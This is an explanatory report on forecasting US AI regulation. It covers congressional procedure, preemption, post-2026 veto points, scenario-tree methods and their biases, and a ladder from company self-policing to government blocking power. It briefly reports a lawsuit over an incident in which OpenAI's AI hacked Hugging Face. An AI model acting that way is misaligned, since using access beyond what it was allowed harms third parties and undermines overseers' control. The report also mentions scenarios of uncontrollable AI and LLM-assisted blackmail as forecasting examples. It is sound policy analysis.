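# Scenario analysis of US AI regulation: industry self-policing or government intervention

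## How AI rules are made in the United States

Scenario analysis of US AI regulation means setting out the ways the United States might govern advanced AI, often with a probability for each. Analysts want to know whether AI companies will keep policing themselves or government will step in, and by which route. Under self-policing, companies write, apply and enforce their own rules, while under government intervention a public authority imposes binding rules, orders or control. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, built by a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

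In early December 2026 the federal government still relied on self-policing. Some states had passed laws, but Congress had passed none aimed at frontier models. Instead, six companies had signed a one-page voluntary pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29. President Donald Trump called it "morally binding", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. In *AI*, a newsletter post on who will write the rules, Parekh (2026) expected that in 2027 the states would keep legislating, Congress would try to legislate, lawsuits would remain an option, and the companies would continue to act on their own. These routes differ greatly in how many people have to agree before a rule takes effect and in how easily a later official can undo it.

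### The routes to a binding rule

A statute is a law that Congress passes and the president signs, or that Congress passes over the president's veto. It is the most powerful of these instruments because Congress can use it to create and fund a new agency, set penalties and override state law. A statute also lasts, because repealing it takes another statute.

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, chiefly to federal agencies. Better Balance's *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017) explains that an order's legal authority must come from either a statute in which Congress gave the president the power or Article II of the Constitution. Executive orders don't require a vote, so a president can issue one quickly and the next president can cancel it just as quickly. On the first day of his second term, Trump revoked President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI.

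Federal agencies can write regulations that have the force of law, usually after publishing a draft and taking public comments. They have only the powers Congress gives them, and A Better Balance quotes the Supreme Court's statement that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers some. An agency that wanted to license frontier models today would therefore have to find the authority in an older law written for another purpose. It would also have to convince a judge that the law grants that authority, and since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

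State legislatures and governors can act without federal permission. A state law applies to companies that do business in the state, and because AI developers sell the same models everywhere, one large state can in practice set rules for the whole country. The *2026 AI Policy and Semiconductor Outlook* from ML Strategies, a Washington consulting firm, reports that many observers see California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, as setting national rules in this way.

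Courts make rules more indirectly. A judge can strike down a state law or an executive order. A judge or jury can also hold a company liable for harm, and other companies then change their conduct to avoid similar liability. The effect of liability depends partly on Congress, which can shield companies from lawsuits or leave them exposed. Parekh notes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants companies to remain open to lawsuits even when they have complied with safety regulation.

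### From bill to law

Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, which then goes to a committee that handles its subject. Most bills die there, because the committee's chair decides whether to hold hearings and whether to schedule a markup, a session in which members amend the bill and vote on it. A bill that the committee approves reaches the full chamber, or "floor", only if the majority party's leaders make time for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the path as "rarely predictable" and notes that many bills skip stages or take them out of order.

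A bill needs a simple majority to pass the House of Representatives, which is 218 votes if all 435 members vote. The majority party also sets the terms of debate, so it can pass almost any bill it wants if its members are united.

In the Senate, a minority can prevent a final vote on a bill by refusing to end debate, a tactic known as the filibuster. Ending debate, called cloture, takes the votes of 60 of the 100 senators, so 41 can block a bill that the other 59 support. Mesa (2026), in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*, traces the tactic to 1806, when the Senate dropped its procedure for closing debate by simple majority. The Constitution does not provide for it. Senators once had to keep talking to hold up a bill, but now they only need to object.

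The Senate set the 60-vote rule itself and can change it. A simple majority can override the written rule by setting a new precedent, a manoeuvre that senators call the nuclear option. Democrats used it in 2013 to exempt most presidential nominations, and Republicans extended the exemption to Supreme Court nominees in 2017. The rule still applies to ordinary bills. Mesa reports that by December 2026 the Democrat Jeff Merkley and the retiring Republican Steve Daines had proposed a smaller reform, which needed 67 votes. It would keep the threshold but cut the floor time after a successful cloture vote from 30 hours to 12, and let bipartisan bills pass by simple majority.

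The Senate does much of its business by unanimous consent. A senator asks that a bill pass, the presiding officer asks whether anyone objects, and if nobody does, the bill passes without a recorded vote. This can take under a minute. A single objection blocks the request, so a failed request shows that at least one senator was opposed but gives little evidence of the other senators' views.

Both chambers must then approve identical text. If their versions differ, they either send amendments back and forth or appoint negotiators to write a compromise, which each chamber must pass. The bill then goes to the president, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. If the president does neither, the bill becomes law only if Congress is in session, as the flow chart by Heitshusen, Manning and Hutchinson shows. Congress can override a veto by a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

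A Congress lasts two years, and bills lapse if they have not become law by the end of it. Sponsors of the AI bills pending in December 2026 would have to introduce them again in January 2027 and start over.

### Ways around the sixty votes

Budget reconciliation is a special procedure for bills on spending and taxes. Debate on these bills has a time limit, so they can't be filibustered and need only 51 votes to pass. But senators can challenge any provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its policy aim, and keeping that provision then takes 60 votes. A requirement that AI companies test their models before release would probably count as such a provision. Republicans still tried to use reconciliation for AI in 2025, with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that they tied to federal money. The Senate rejected the moratorium 99–1, which ML Strategies takes as a sign of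 how contested the idea was even among Republicans.

The other way to pass a measure that lacks the votes on its own is to attach it to a must-pass bill, meaning one that Congress is expected to enact whatever else happens. Members often try this with the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades, because they expect few colleagues to vote it down over one unwelcome section. The Senate's 60-vote threshold still applies to the whole package. Attaching a measure also gives a few committee and party leaders more control over it, since they settle the final text in private and can drop the measure without anyone voting on it.

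Neither method gets around the president, who can veto a reconciliation bill or a defense bill like any other.

### Preemption: floors and ceilings

Much of the dispute over a federal AI law is about what would happen to state laws already in force. Under the Constitution, federal law is supreme and can displace state law on the same subject, which is called preemption.

Congress can preempt state laws expressly by stating in a statute which ones it displaces. Courts can also infer preemption when the statute does not mention it. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) divides this implied preemption into two kinds. In field preemption, federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that it leaves no room for state law. In conflict preemption, either a company cannot obey both laws at once or the state law obstructs what Congress set out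 to do. Courts may look for implied preemption even when a statute has an express clause, so the reach of almost any federal AI law will be somewhat uncertain until they have ruled on it.

The most politically important choice is whether a federal law sets a floor or a ceiling. A federal floor is a minimum that states may exceed. ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law organisation, gives the example of the Clean Water Act, which displaces state pollution standards weaker than the federal one and leaves stricter ones in place. A federal ceiling is a limit that states may not exceed. If Congress required AI developers to report serious safety incidents within fifteen days, a floor would still let a state require reports within three days, while a ceiling would make fifteen days the rule everywhere.

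Drafters can mix the two, for instance with a ceiling on safety testing and a floor on child protection. They can also add a savings clause, which preserves certain state powers. A one-page guide from Duke University (2022) lists savings clauses that preserve people's right to sue under state law, and also sunset clauses, which make a provision expire after a set time. Two bills that news reports describe as "preempting state AI laws" can therefore do very different things. The 2025 moratorium was an extreme case because it would have blocked state rules without putting any federal safety rules in their place.

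The White House and part of the industry disagree about whether federal law should override state AI laws. In March 2026 Trump sent Congress a roadmap for a federal framework that would do so. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress’ Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass that year. Amodei argued on November 30 that any federal law should mainly set minimum standards that states could exceed.

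### Who can block a law from January 2027

A veto point is a person or body whose refusal stops a measure. The midterm elections of November 3, 2026 changed who holds most of them. Democrats won control of the Senate, as PBS News reported on election night in *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026). They will have a 56–44 majority there, counting independents who sit with the party, according to *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team* (Stanton, 2026). In the House, Democrats had won 260 seats by December 4, at least 87 more than the Republicans, with two races uncalled, according to *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (Lee, 2026). Republicans keep control of both chambers until the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027.

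The table sets these numbers against each threshold, assuming that every member votes and every Democrat votes the same way.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| Pass a reconciliation bill in the Senate | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| End debate on an ordinary bill in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 (28 if Democrats win both uncalled races) |
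| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' choice for Speaker, will control what reaches the floor. Michele Swers, a political scientist at Georgetown University, told Lee that small factions can wield a lot of influence when a majority is narrow. But with 260 seats, Jeffries can lose 42 Democrats and still pass a bill without Republican votes.

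In the Senate, Chuck Schumer will set the schedule as majority leader, and Democrats will chair the committees. Republicans can filibuster as long as the rule survives. Schumer won the leadership on December 1 by 38 votes to 12 against Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to end the filibuster. Asked that day about abolishing it, Schumer said only that Democratic senators would discuss the matter "at great length" (Stella, 2026, *Schumer evades question on ending filibuster after being elected Democratic Senate leader*).

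Trump can veto bills until January 2029. Mesa therefore expects no showdown over the filibuster before the 2028 election, since abolishing it would hurt Democrats politically and Trump would still veto their bills. To pass an AI law over his veto, Democrats would need the votes of at least 28 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Trump has asked for a law to override state AI laws, but it cannot reach a vote in the new Congress unless Democratic leaders schedule it or accept it as part of a larger bill. Any federal AI statute passed in 2027 or 2028 will therefore almost certainly be acceptable to both Trump and the Democratic leadership.

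None of these people can stop a state legislature from passing a law or a judge from ruling on one. The president can sign executive orders without congressional approval.

### Timeline, July 2023 to December 2026

- **July 21, 2023:** Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the Biden White House.
- **October 30, 2023:** Biden signs an executive order on AI safety.
- **September 29, 2024:** California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill.
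- **January 20, 2025:** Trump revokes Biden's order.
- **July 1, 2025:** The Senate votes 99–1 against a moratorium on state AI laws.
- **July 23, 2025:** The White House publishes its AI Action Plan.
- **September 29, 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53.
- **December 11, 2025:** Trump signs an executive order aimed at state AI laws.
- **December 2025:** New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act, a frontier AI law similar to SB 53.
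- **March 2026:** Trump asks Congress for a federal framework that overrides state AI laws.
- **September 29, 2026:** Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- **November 3, 2026:** Democrats win both houses of Congress.
- **November 30, 2026:** Amodei publishes proposals for a federal frontier AI law.
- **December 1, 2026:** Senate Democrats choose Schumer as majority leader for the new Congress.

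## How a scenario tree is built and where it misleads

A scenario tree is a diagram that splits the future at successive uncertain events and puts a probability on each split. Each path, or branch, ends in one outcome, such as a signed federal law or two more years of self-policing. The method suits US AI regulation because a bill must pass a series of veto points, and each vote has only a few possible results. Analysts of AI also write scenario sets and narrative forecasts, which readers can easily mistake for trees.

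### Scenario sets, narrative forecasts and trees

A scenario set describes several possible futures and leaves open how likely each one is. The British government's science office, GO-Science, published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026. Its analysts chose six critical uncertainties and combined them in different ways to write five narratives. They note that the five are not mutually exclusive, because the real future will contain elements of each. Officials can test a policy against all five, but because the narratives overlap, nobody could give them probabilities that add up to one.

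*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), looks more like a tree, because each of its five scenarios forks into two endings. In one ending, hackers use openly published models to attack businesses and local governments, and the United States, the European Union and China then ban open publication of models trained above a certain scale. This ending shows how a shock might lead to regulation. But CFG chose its scenarios to be plausible and thought-provoking, and did not estimate how likely each of the ten endings is.

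A narrative forecast follows one path in detail. *AI 2027*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes an intelligence explosion beginning in late 2027. Many readers took that date as the authors' central estimate. One author later told a reader that the authors had spread their probabilities over several years and that their medians were later than 2027. That author's median was 2028, and a colleague's was 2030 or 2032.

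The outcomes in a scenario tree exclude one another and cover every possibility, and each has a probability. An analyst can therefore use the tree to estimate how likely a federal AI law is by a given date, and another analyst can dispute a particular number in it.

### Scenario planning and probability forecasting

Herman Kahn, a physicist and mathematician at the RAND Corporation, developed scenarios after the Second World War to help the US government think about nuclear war. RAND, a research organisation set up by the Air Force, first tried to calculate a strategy. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) recount in *A Better Crystal Ball* that one early model recommended sending a fleet of ageing bombers without bombs to overwhelm Soviet air defences, because the United States had too little fissile material to arm them. No two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war, so Kahn proposed using invented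 case histories as a substitute for experience.

The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell adapted the idea for business. Its 1965 planning system looked six years ahead and assumed what Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, called "more of the same". Pierre Wack, who directed Shell's study of the business environment from 1971 to 1981, had first tried scenarios at its French subsidiary. His team there combined two uncertainties, how much natural gas would be available and whether France would liberalise its oil market, into four scenarios. Managers could do little with them because they already knew that both things were uncertain.

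Wack's team then separated uncertainties from "predetermined elements", meaning events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to appear. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, for example, the towns downstream can expect high water within days. The team saw that no major oil exporter had both ample reserves and the ability to spend much more oil revenue. The countries with the most oil to sell would therefore have reason to limit production, and prices would rise. In September 1972 the team showed Shell's top managers a set of scenarios that included a supply disruption in 1975, and the disruption came in autumn 1973. Even so, Wack judged that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres had really acted on the scenarios.

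The same distinction applies to AI regulation. Democratic control of both houses from January 2027 and Trump's veto power until January 2029 are close to predetermined, so an analyst can treat them as starting conditions. Whether four Republican senators would vote to end debate on a particular AI bill is uncertain, so the tree should split on that question.

Scenario planners usually avoid probabilities because they believe so many futures are possible that people can only judge which ones are plausible. Harvard Business Review (2013) wrote that Shell's scenario planning was never really about predicting the future, and Wack's aim was to change how managers pictured the world. This makes the method hard to evaluate, since a scenario that never happens may still have served its purpose.

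Probability forecasters put percentages on narrow questions and score their answers against what happens. The psychologist Philip Tetlock helped found this field with a twenty-year study of political experts. LeCompte, reviewing Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, summarises the main finding as experts barely outperforming chance. Tetlock later led a team of volunteers in a government forecasting tournament and found people who did much better. But Scoblic and Tetlock warn that even the best forecasters do little better than random guessing on events three to five years away. Narrow questions may also miss what a policymaker wants to know.

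Scoblic and Tetlock proposed combining scenario planning with forecasting through clusters of short-term questions. Planners first write contrasting scenarios, then look for events in the next year or two that would be more likely if the world were heading toward one scenario rather than another. Forecasters estimate the probability of each event. For a scenario in which China dominates the world by 2050, one question was whether China would control a particular island in the South China Sea by the end of 2020. Each answer reveals little about 2050, but the scenario becomes more credible if many of the answers support it.

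Other organisations have taken up parts of this proposal. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) launched a pilot project called Foretell, which its *Future Indices* describes as a way to make big scenarios about technology and security easier to quantify with crowd forecasts. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* also draws on it. Planners and forecasters continued to disagree, and Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) returned to the dispute in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* after the journal *Foresight* had built a special section around their article.

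### Building a tree step by step

An analyst starts by choosing the outcome to forecast and the time horizon. For example, the question could be whether a federal statute requiring developers of frontier models to test them before release will take effect before January 3, 2029. That date is a natural horizon because the next Congress ends then. "Will Congress regulate AI seriously?" is too vague, because people could still disagree about the answer afterward. Forecasters call the written rules for settling a question its resolution criteria.

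The next step is to choose the uncertain events and order them. For a bill, most of these occur at veto points. An event belongs in the tree only if its result would change the probability of the outcome. Each added event multiplies the number of branches, so five yes-or-no events give up to 32.

The possibilities at every split must be exclusive and exhaustive, meaning that exactly one of them will happen. "Companies police themselves", "states regulate" and "Congress passes a law" fail this test because all three can happen in the same year. The analyst can fix this by asking one question at a time, such as whether Congress passes a law and then, on each branch, whether a large state passes one. If there are too many possibilities to name, the analyst can add a catch-all branch for the rest.

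The analyst then assigns each event at a split a conditional probability, which is its chance of happening given the earlier events on the branch. Multiplying these probabilities along a branch gives the probability of its outcome. If several branches lead to the same outcome, the analyst adds their probabilities.

Suppose a bill has a 0.4 chance of clearing committee. If it does, it has a 0.3 chance of passing both chambers, and if it passes both, there is a 0.7 chance that the president signs it. These numbers are invented, and the example ignores the small chance that Congress overrides a veto.

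| Branch | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bill dies in committee | 0.6 | 0.600 |
| Bill clears committee but fails in a chamber | 0.4 × 0.7 | 0.280 |
| Bill passes both chambers but the president vetoes it | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3 | 0.036 |
| Bill becomes law | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.084 |
| Total | | 1.000 |

The chance that this bill becomes law is 8.4%, although none of the three steps looks hopeless. The result is also sensitive to small changes in the estimates. Raising each one by 0.1 gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 16%, nearly twice as much.

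A common mistake is to use an unconditional probability where the tree needs a conditional one. If 0.3 were the chance that any newly introduced AI bill passes both chambers, it would already include the risk of dying in committee, and multiplying it by 0.4 would count that risk twice. The probability that the president signs a bill must also be conditional on Congress passing it. Congressional leaders rarely give floor time to a bill they expect the president to veto, so the bills that reach Trump's desk will be more acceptable to him than AI bills in general.

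Experts also tend to estimate probabilities as if their view of the world were correct. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that few of Tetlock's experts spontaneously allowed for the possibility that they were wrong. Suppose an analyst is 75% sure that Trump wants a federal AI law, and thinks he would sign the bill with probability 0.85 if he does and 0.25 if he doesn't. The tree should then give a signature a probability of 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.7, rather than 0.85.

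Some forecasters distrust multiplying probabilities along a chain. The blogger niplav lists several well-known uses of the method, including work by Joe Carlsmith and Robin Hanson, and several critics, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Gwern, who argue that it reliably underestimates the chance of an event. It can do so because the chain may omit some routes to the outcome. In the example, if the bill fails on its own, there might still be a 0.1 chance that negotiators add its text to a must-pass bill that becomes law. This second route would add 0.916 × 0.1, or about 9.2%, raising the total chance of the law from 8.4% to 17.6%. Estimating the final outcome directly as well provides a check. If the direct estimate is far from the tree's total, either a route is missing or one of the numbers is wrong.

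### Choosing the events most worth asking about

An analyst could ask about hundreds of events, but most would have little effect on the final estimate. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute paper, tested a way to find the useful ones. It examined whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, but the method applies to any distant or complex outcome.

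Researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people whose past forecasts were unusually accurate. In an interview of about an hour, each person first estimated the probability of extinction. The interviewer then asked which events had at least a 10% chance of occurring and would greatly change this estimate, and what the new estimate would be if each occurred. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions with precise resolution criteria.

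McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change the estimate of the final outcome. It depends on both the size of the change and the chance that the event happens. In the example of the bill, committee approval would raise the chance of a law from 8.4% to 21%, and a refusal would lower it to zero. Approval has a 40% chance, so the estimate would move by about ten percentage points on average. Abolishing the filibuster might raise the chance of a law to 30%, but if abolition has only a 2% chance, the average movement is less than one point, so the committee vote is by far the better question. The formula that McCaslin and colleagues used is more elaborate than this average and gives the share of the uncertainty about the final outcome that a question can be expected to remove.

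Eight superforecasters rated 13 of the interview questions alongside ten popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than every platform question. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions, a statistically significant difference (p = .025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could have been due to chance.

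The comparison set a fairly low bar, since users of forecasting platforms often choose questions because they find them interesting, not because they indicate something else. The ratings also depended on few people. The top-ranked question for 2030, about AI systems cutting many people off from money, voting or the internet, owed much of its score to one respondent. As a check, the researchers included a question picked at random from the bottom half of their first screening. The experts ranked it second for 2030, so the screening was evidently unreliable. The study also doesn't test whether forecasters will change their minds as much as they expected, which nobody can check until the questions start to resolve.

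The practical difficulty in building a scenario tree for AI regulation is the amount of work. McCaslin and colleagues call their process labour-intensive and recommend shorter interviews that produce one or two questions each.

### Two uses of scenarios in AI policy

In 2023 Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, held a two-day workshop that combined scenarios with forecasts. The organisers described four possible worlds in 2030, which differed in how fast AI took off, how many actors led the field, and whether companies and countries cooperated or competed. Experts named developments that would push the world towards each one, and the organisers ranked them by importance. For the top twenty or so, the organisers listed policies that the US government or the leading companies might adopt and wrote forecasting questions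 about them.

Small teams of technical experts, policy experts and professional forecasters then answered the questions. On hardware policy, for example, they put the chance that more than ten actors would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 at 51% under one condition and 68% under another. Such a gap is more useful to a policymaker than a single forecast because it estimates how much difference a policy could make. But only five or six people answered the average question, so one strong opinion could shift the median. Metaculus itself described the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience".

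One group wrote a story about a lasting pause in AI development. A terrorist cell uses a language model to collect and fabricate blackmail material on politicians in five countries, several politicians kill themselves, and an Interpol task force uncovers the plot. The scandal leads to American pressure for a treaty against very large training runs. China resists at first, then complies in return for access to AI chips. The story gives a clear mechanism for government intervention, but that mechanism depends on many events happening in the right order.

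The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes that anyone with a policy proposal test it by writing a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better. At each point the writer has to work out what happens next and whether any actor could do better by behaving differently. If no such scenario can be written, the proposal has a serious flaw, but writing one proves much less. The group compares such a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which a client should require but which does not by itself earn the contract.

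The test can expose proposals that do little more than appeal to popular values, such as "democratic" development of AI, without explaining how they would work. It can also expose proposals that overlook the incentives a government or company would have to break an agreement. The AI Futures Project found a flaw in its draft scenario, in which the United States and China agreed to pause before AI became a superhuman programmer. A robust agreement would need technology to verify compliance, and much of that technology did not exist. The group then added a crash programme to develop it.

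Legal liability is a more disputed example. In the world of *AI 2027*, a leading company is unsure whether it can control its newest system, while a Chinese rival is two months behind. The AI Futures Project argues that making the company liable for harm would not solve this problem. It accepts that liability could help in a world where the main danger is misuse by criminals, or as part of a larger package. The disagreement is then about which world is more likely, and a scenario tree can represent that directly.

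One reader objected that the method breaks down with a president like Trump, whose decisions on tariffs and export controls the reader thought were driven by ego or whim. An author replied that incentives are only a sanity check. A plan that needs a major actor to behave against its own interests is less credible, but may still be plausible if there is a good argument that the actor will do so. Another reader pointed out that every scenario makes assumptions about who may decide and who may override whom. These assumptions matter a great deal for US regulation, where a scenario with a federal licensing agency, for instance, needs a believable account of how both the Democratic leadership and Trump came to accept it.

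The AI Futures Project acknowledges drawbacks to writing such a scenario. A story follows one path, and it would be awkward to write that an event happens "with 38% probability". A writer who imagines a future in detail may also come to think it more likely than it is.

### Detailed stories seem too likely

Two events together can never be more probable than either one alone. People often judge otherwise, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman published experiments on it, with professional forecasters among the participants.

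An experiment at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982 had 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and relations would be completely suspended that year. An invasion was only one of the ways a suspension could have come about, so the probability of both events had to be lower than that of a suspension alone. Yet the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47% for both events and 0.14% for the suspension alone.

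In two other pairs, people also rated the more detailed scenario as more likely. Forecasters gave a 30% fall in US oil consumption a probability of 0.22%, but gave the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices 0.36%. A group of 245 students estimated the probability of a North American flood that drowned more than 1,000 people at 2.2%, and of such a flood following a California earthquake at 3.1%. Different people saw the two versions, so no individual gave contradictory estimates. An analyst who reads one scenario at a time also has no other version to compare it with.

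Tversky and Kahneman attribute the error to the causal link. People find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than to judge how likely both are, and their high estimate for the first raises their estimate for the second. The same error could occur in scenarios about AI. "Congress passes a frontier AI law in 2027" may sound doubtful, while "after an AI-assisted attack on the power grid, Congress passes a frontier AI law in 2027" sounds convincing. The second statement must be less likely, since Congress could also pass a law without an attack.

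The researchers used a simpler question about a health survey to test several remedies on students. They asked what share of men had had a heart attack, and what share were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Students made the error here if they gave a higher answer to the second question.

| How the researchers put the question | Students | Share making the error |
|---|---|---|
| In percentages | 147 | 65% |
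| In percentages, after also estimating the share of men over 55 | 159 | 31% |
| As numbers out of 100 men | 117 | 25% |
| As numbers out of 100 men, after also estimating how many were over 55 | 360 | 11% |

The two changes together removed most of the errors. An analyst can apply both by imagining 100 futures that start from the present and counting those with an AI attack, those with a federal law and those with both. But the researchers tested the changes on students estimating facts about a population, and the effect on political forecasts may be smaller. In another of their problems, about the likely career of a woman called Linda, arguments and bets did much less to prevent the error.

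A tree also protects against the fallacy, because a product of probabilities can't be larger than any of its factors. In 1972, Shell's planners used the same reasoning against a comforting scenario they called the "three miracles", in which oil stayed plentiful. One of the miracles was that all the main oil provinces would yield new discoveries. Wack reports that Shell's exploration staff gave each province about a 30% chance of yielding the necessary reserves. If three provinces had independent chances, the probability of all three succeeding would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. When the managers saw how many things had to go right, they took the possibility of a disruption more seriously.

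### Branches left off the tree

An analyst who multiplies correctly can still go wrong by leaving out a branch. The classic experiment used a fault tree, which sorts the possible causes of a failure into categories. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a tree of reasons a car might not start. The full version had seven main branches, including the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, vandalism and, last, "all other problems". They asked people to imagine 100 cars that would not start and divide them among the branches.

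Other participants saw a shorter tree without three of the main branches. They should have put all the failures that belonged on those branches under "all other problems", but they put most of them elsewhere. Experienced mechanics who saw the full tree attributed about 44% of failures to something other than the battery, the fuel system or the engine. With the shorter tree, mechanics put only about 22% of failures in the branch that covered all those other causes. They surely knew about ignition systems, but they gave too little weight to causes the tree did not list.

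Students made the same error. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust completely. Expertise in AI policy therefore reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it.

A tree with branches for a federal statute, state laws and continued self-policing omits a court judgment that changes how every developer behaves, and safety conditions in military contracts. If the analyst puts all such possibilities in a catch-all branch and gives it 5%, that figure may be low only because the branch has so little detail. The remedy is to list what the branch could contain before giving it a probability. The mechanics' answers suggest that this has a large effect, since the share roughly doubled when the causes were spelled out.

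Splitting a branch into several can also make its estimated probability too high. Fischhoff and colleagues found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two. If an analyst divides federal legislation into a licensing law, a transparency law and a law that only overrides state rules, but leaves self-policing as one branch, federal legislation will probably get too much weight. Analysts can limit this by estimating the broad category first, then its parts, and treating the difference between the first estimate and the sum of the parts as a measure of uncertainty. The experiment does not establish which of the two is closer to the truth. A record of how often past events fell outside the branches analysts named would help, but few analysts keep one.

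### Probabilities that add up to more than one

The probabilities of mutually exclusive and exhaustive outcomes must add up to one. In his 2005 book, Tetlock described asking experts to work through detailed scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada. As the experts imagined how each future could come about, they raised its probability without lowering the others by the same amount, so their totals rose above one.

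The exercises most affected the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and are willing to criticise their own. Foxes could imagine more ways for each future to happen, so they inflated more of the probabilities. Over the whole study, foxes forecast better than hedgehogs, who interpret events through one big theory, so scenario exercises may do the most harm to the people whose judgement is otherwise best.

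The simplest correction is to divide each probability by the total. Suppose an analyst assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.2 to four mutually exclusive outcomes for AI regulation. These add up to 1.25, and dividing each by 1.25 gives 0.4, 0.24, 0.2 and 0.16, which add up to one. The new numbers are consistent but may not be accurate, because the analyst may not have exaggerated every outcome in the same proportion. The most vividly described outcome probably needs a larger cut. Working down from the top of a tree keeps the total at one, because each split only divides the probability that has reached it.

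Training also improves accuracy, though modestly. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to one of two 45-minute courses or to no training before a tournament that began in September 2011. The scenario course taught people to imagine more futures, use decision trees and avoid probabilities that add up to more than one. The probability course taught them to start from base rates, average several estimates and guard against overconfidence. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst).

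Both courses improved accuracy over the first year, and the probability course helped more. Among people who worked alone, forecasts made in the first week of a question scored 0.44 without training, 0.41 after the scenario course and 0.40 after the probability course. In the middle two weeks, the scenario group scored 0.40, the same as the untrained group, while the probability group scored 0.36. The researchers kept only the probability course for the second year. The scenario course combined several lessons, so the results do not show how much of its benefit came from the warning about totals.

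## Where self-policing ends and government intervention begins

The outcomes at the end of a scenario tree must be mutually exclusive, but "self-policing" and "government intervention" overlap. On September 29, 2026, Trump told reporters that AI companies "understand that they have to self-police", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Yet the president had also signed the companies' pledge, and a California law already required the largest developers to publish safety plans. Two analysts who agreed on these facts could classify that day differently, one as self-policing and the other as intervention.

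The labels "self-policing" and "government intervention" combine four questions: who writes the rule, who checks whether companies follow it, who can punish a company that breaks it, and who can stop a model. The answers often differ for the same rule.

### Four questions about any rule

A company can write a safety rule alone, a legislature or agency can write it, or they can share the work. For example, a law might require every developer to have a plan for keeping its models from helping terrorists make biological weapons, but let each developer decide what its plan contains.

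The company's own staff, an auditor it hires or a government inspector can check compliance. How much the checker gets to see matters as much as who the checker is. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists ways a developer could undermine an outside test, such as supplying a weaker version of the model or one trained to refuse dangerous requests. Barnett and Scher also ask how a developer could prove that the model it sells is the one the testers examined.

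Only penalties for breaking the rule in question should count, because companies are always subject to general law. OpenAI, for example, faces a class action in California over an incident in which its AI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The plaintiffs are suing under a law about computer access and fraud, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. If such lawsuits counted, no company could be said to police itself.

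A company can always decide not to release its own model, as OpenAI did the day before the accord, when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The answer to the fourth question depends on whether anyone outside OpenAI could have stopped the release if the company had gone ahead. The power to fine a company is weaker than the power to stop a release, since a rich company can pay the fine and keep selling.

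### The ladder

Arranging the answers by how much power lies outside the company gives a ladder with five rungs.

| Rung | Who writes the rule | Who checks | Who can punish a breach | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company | The company | The company | The company |
| Public pledge | Companies, sometimes with officials | The company, its auditor, or a government tester it admits | No public authority | The company |
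| Co-regulation | Lawmakers require disclosure or audits; companies or auditors supply much of the content | The company, an auditor or a regulator | A regulator or court | The company |
| Blocking power | Lawmakers or an agency | An agency, or a tester it approves | An agency or court | A public authority |
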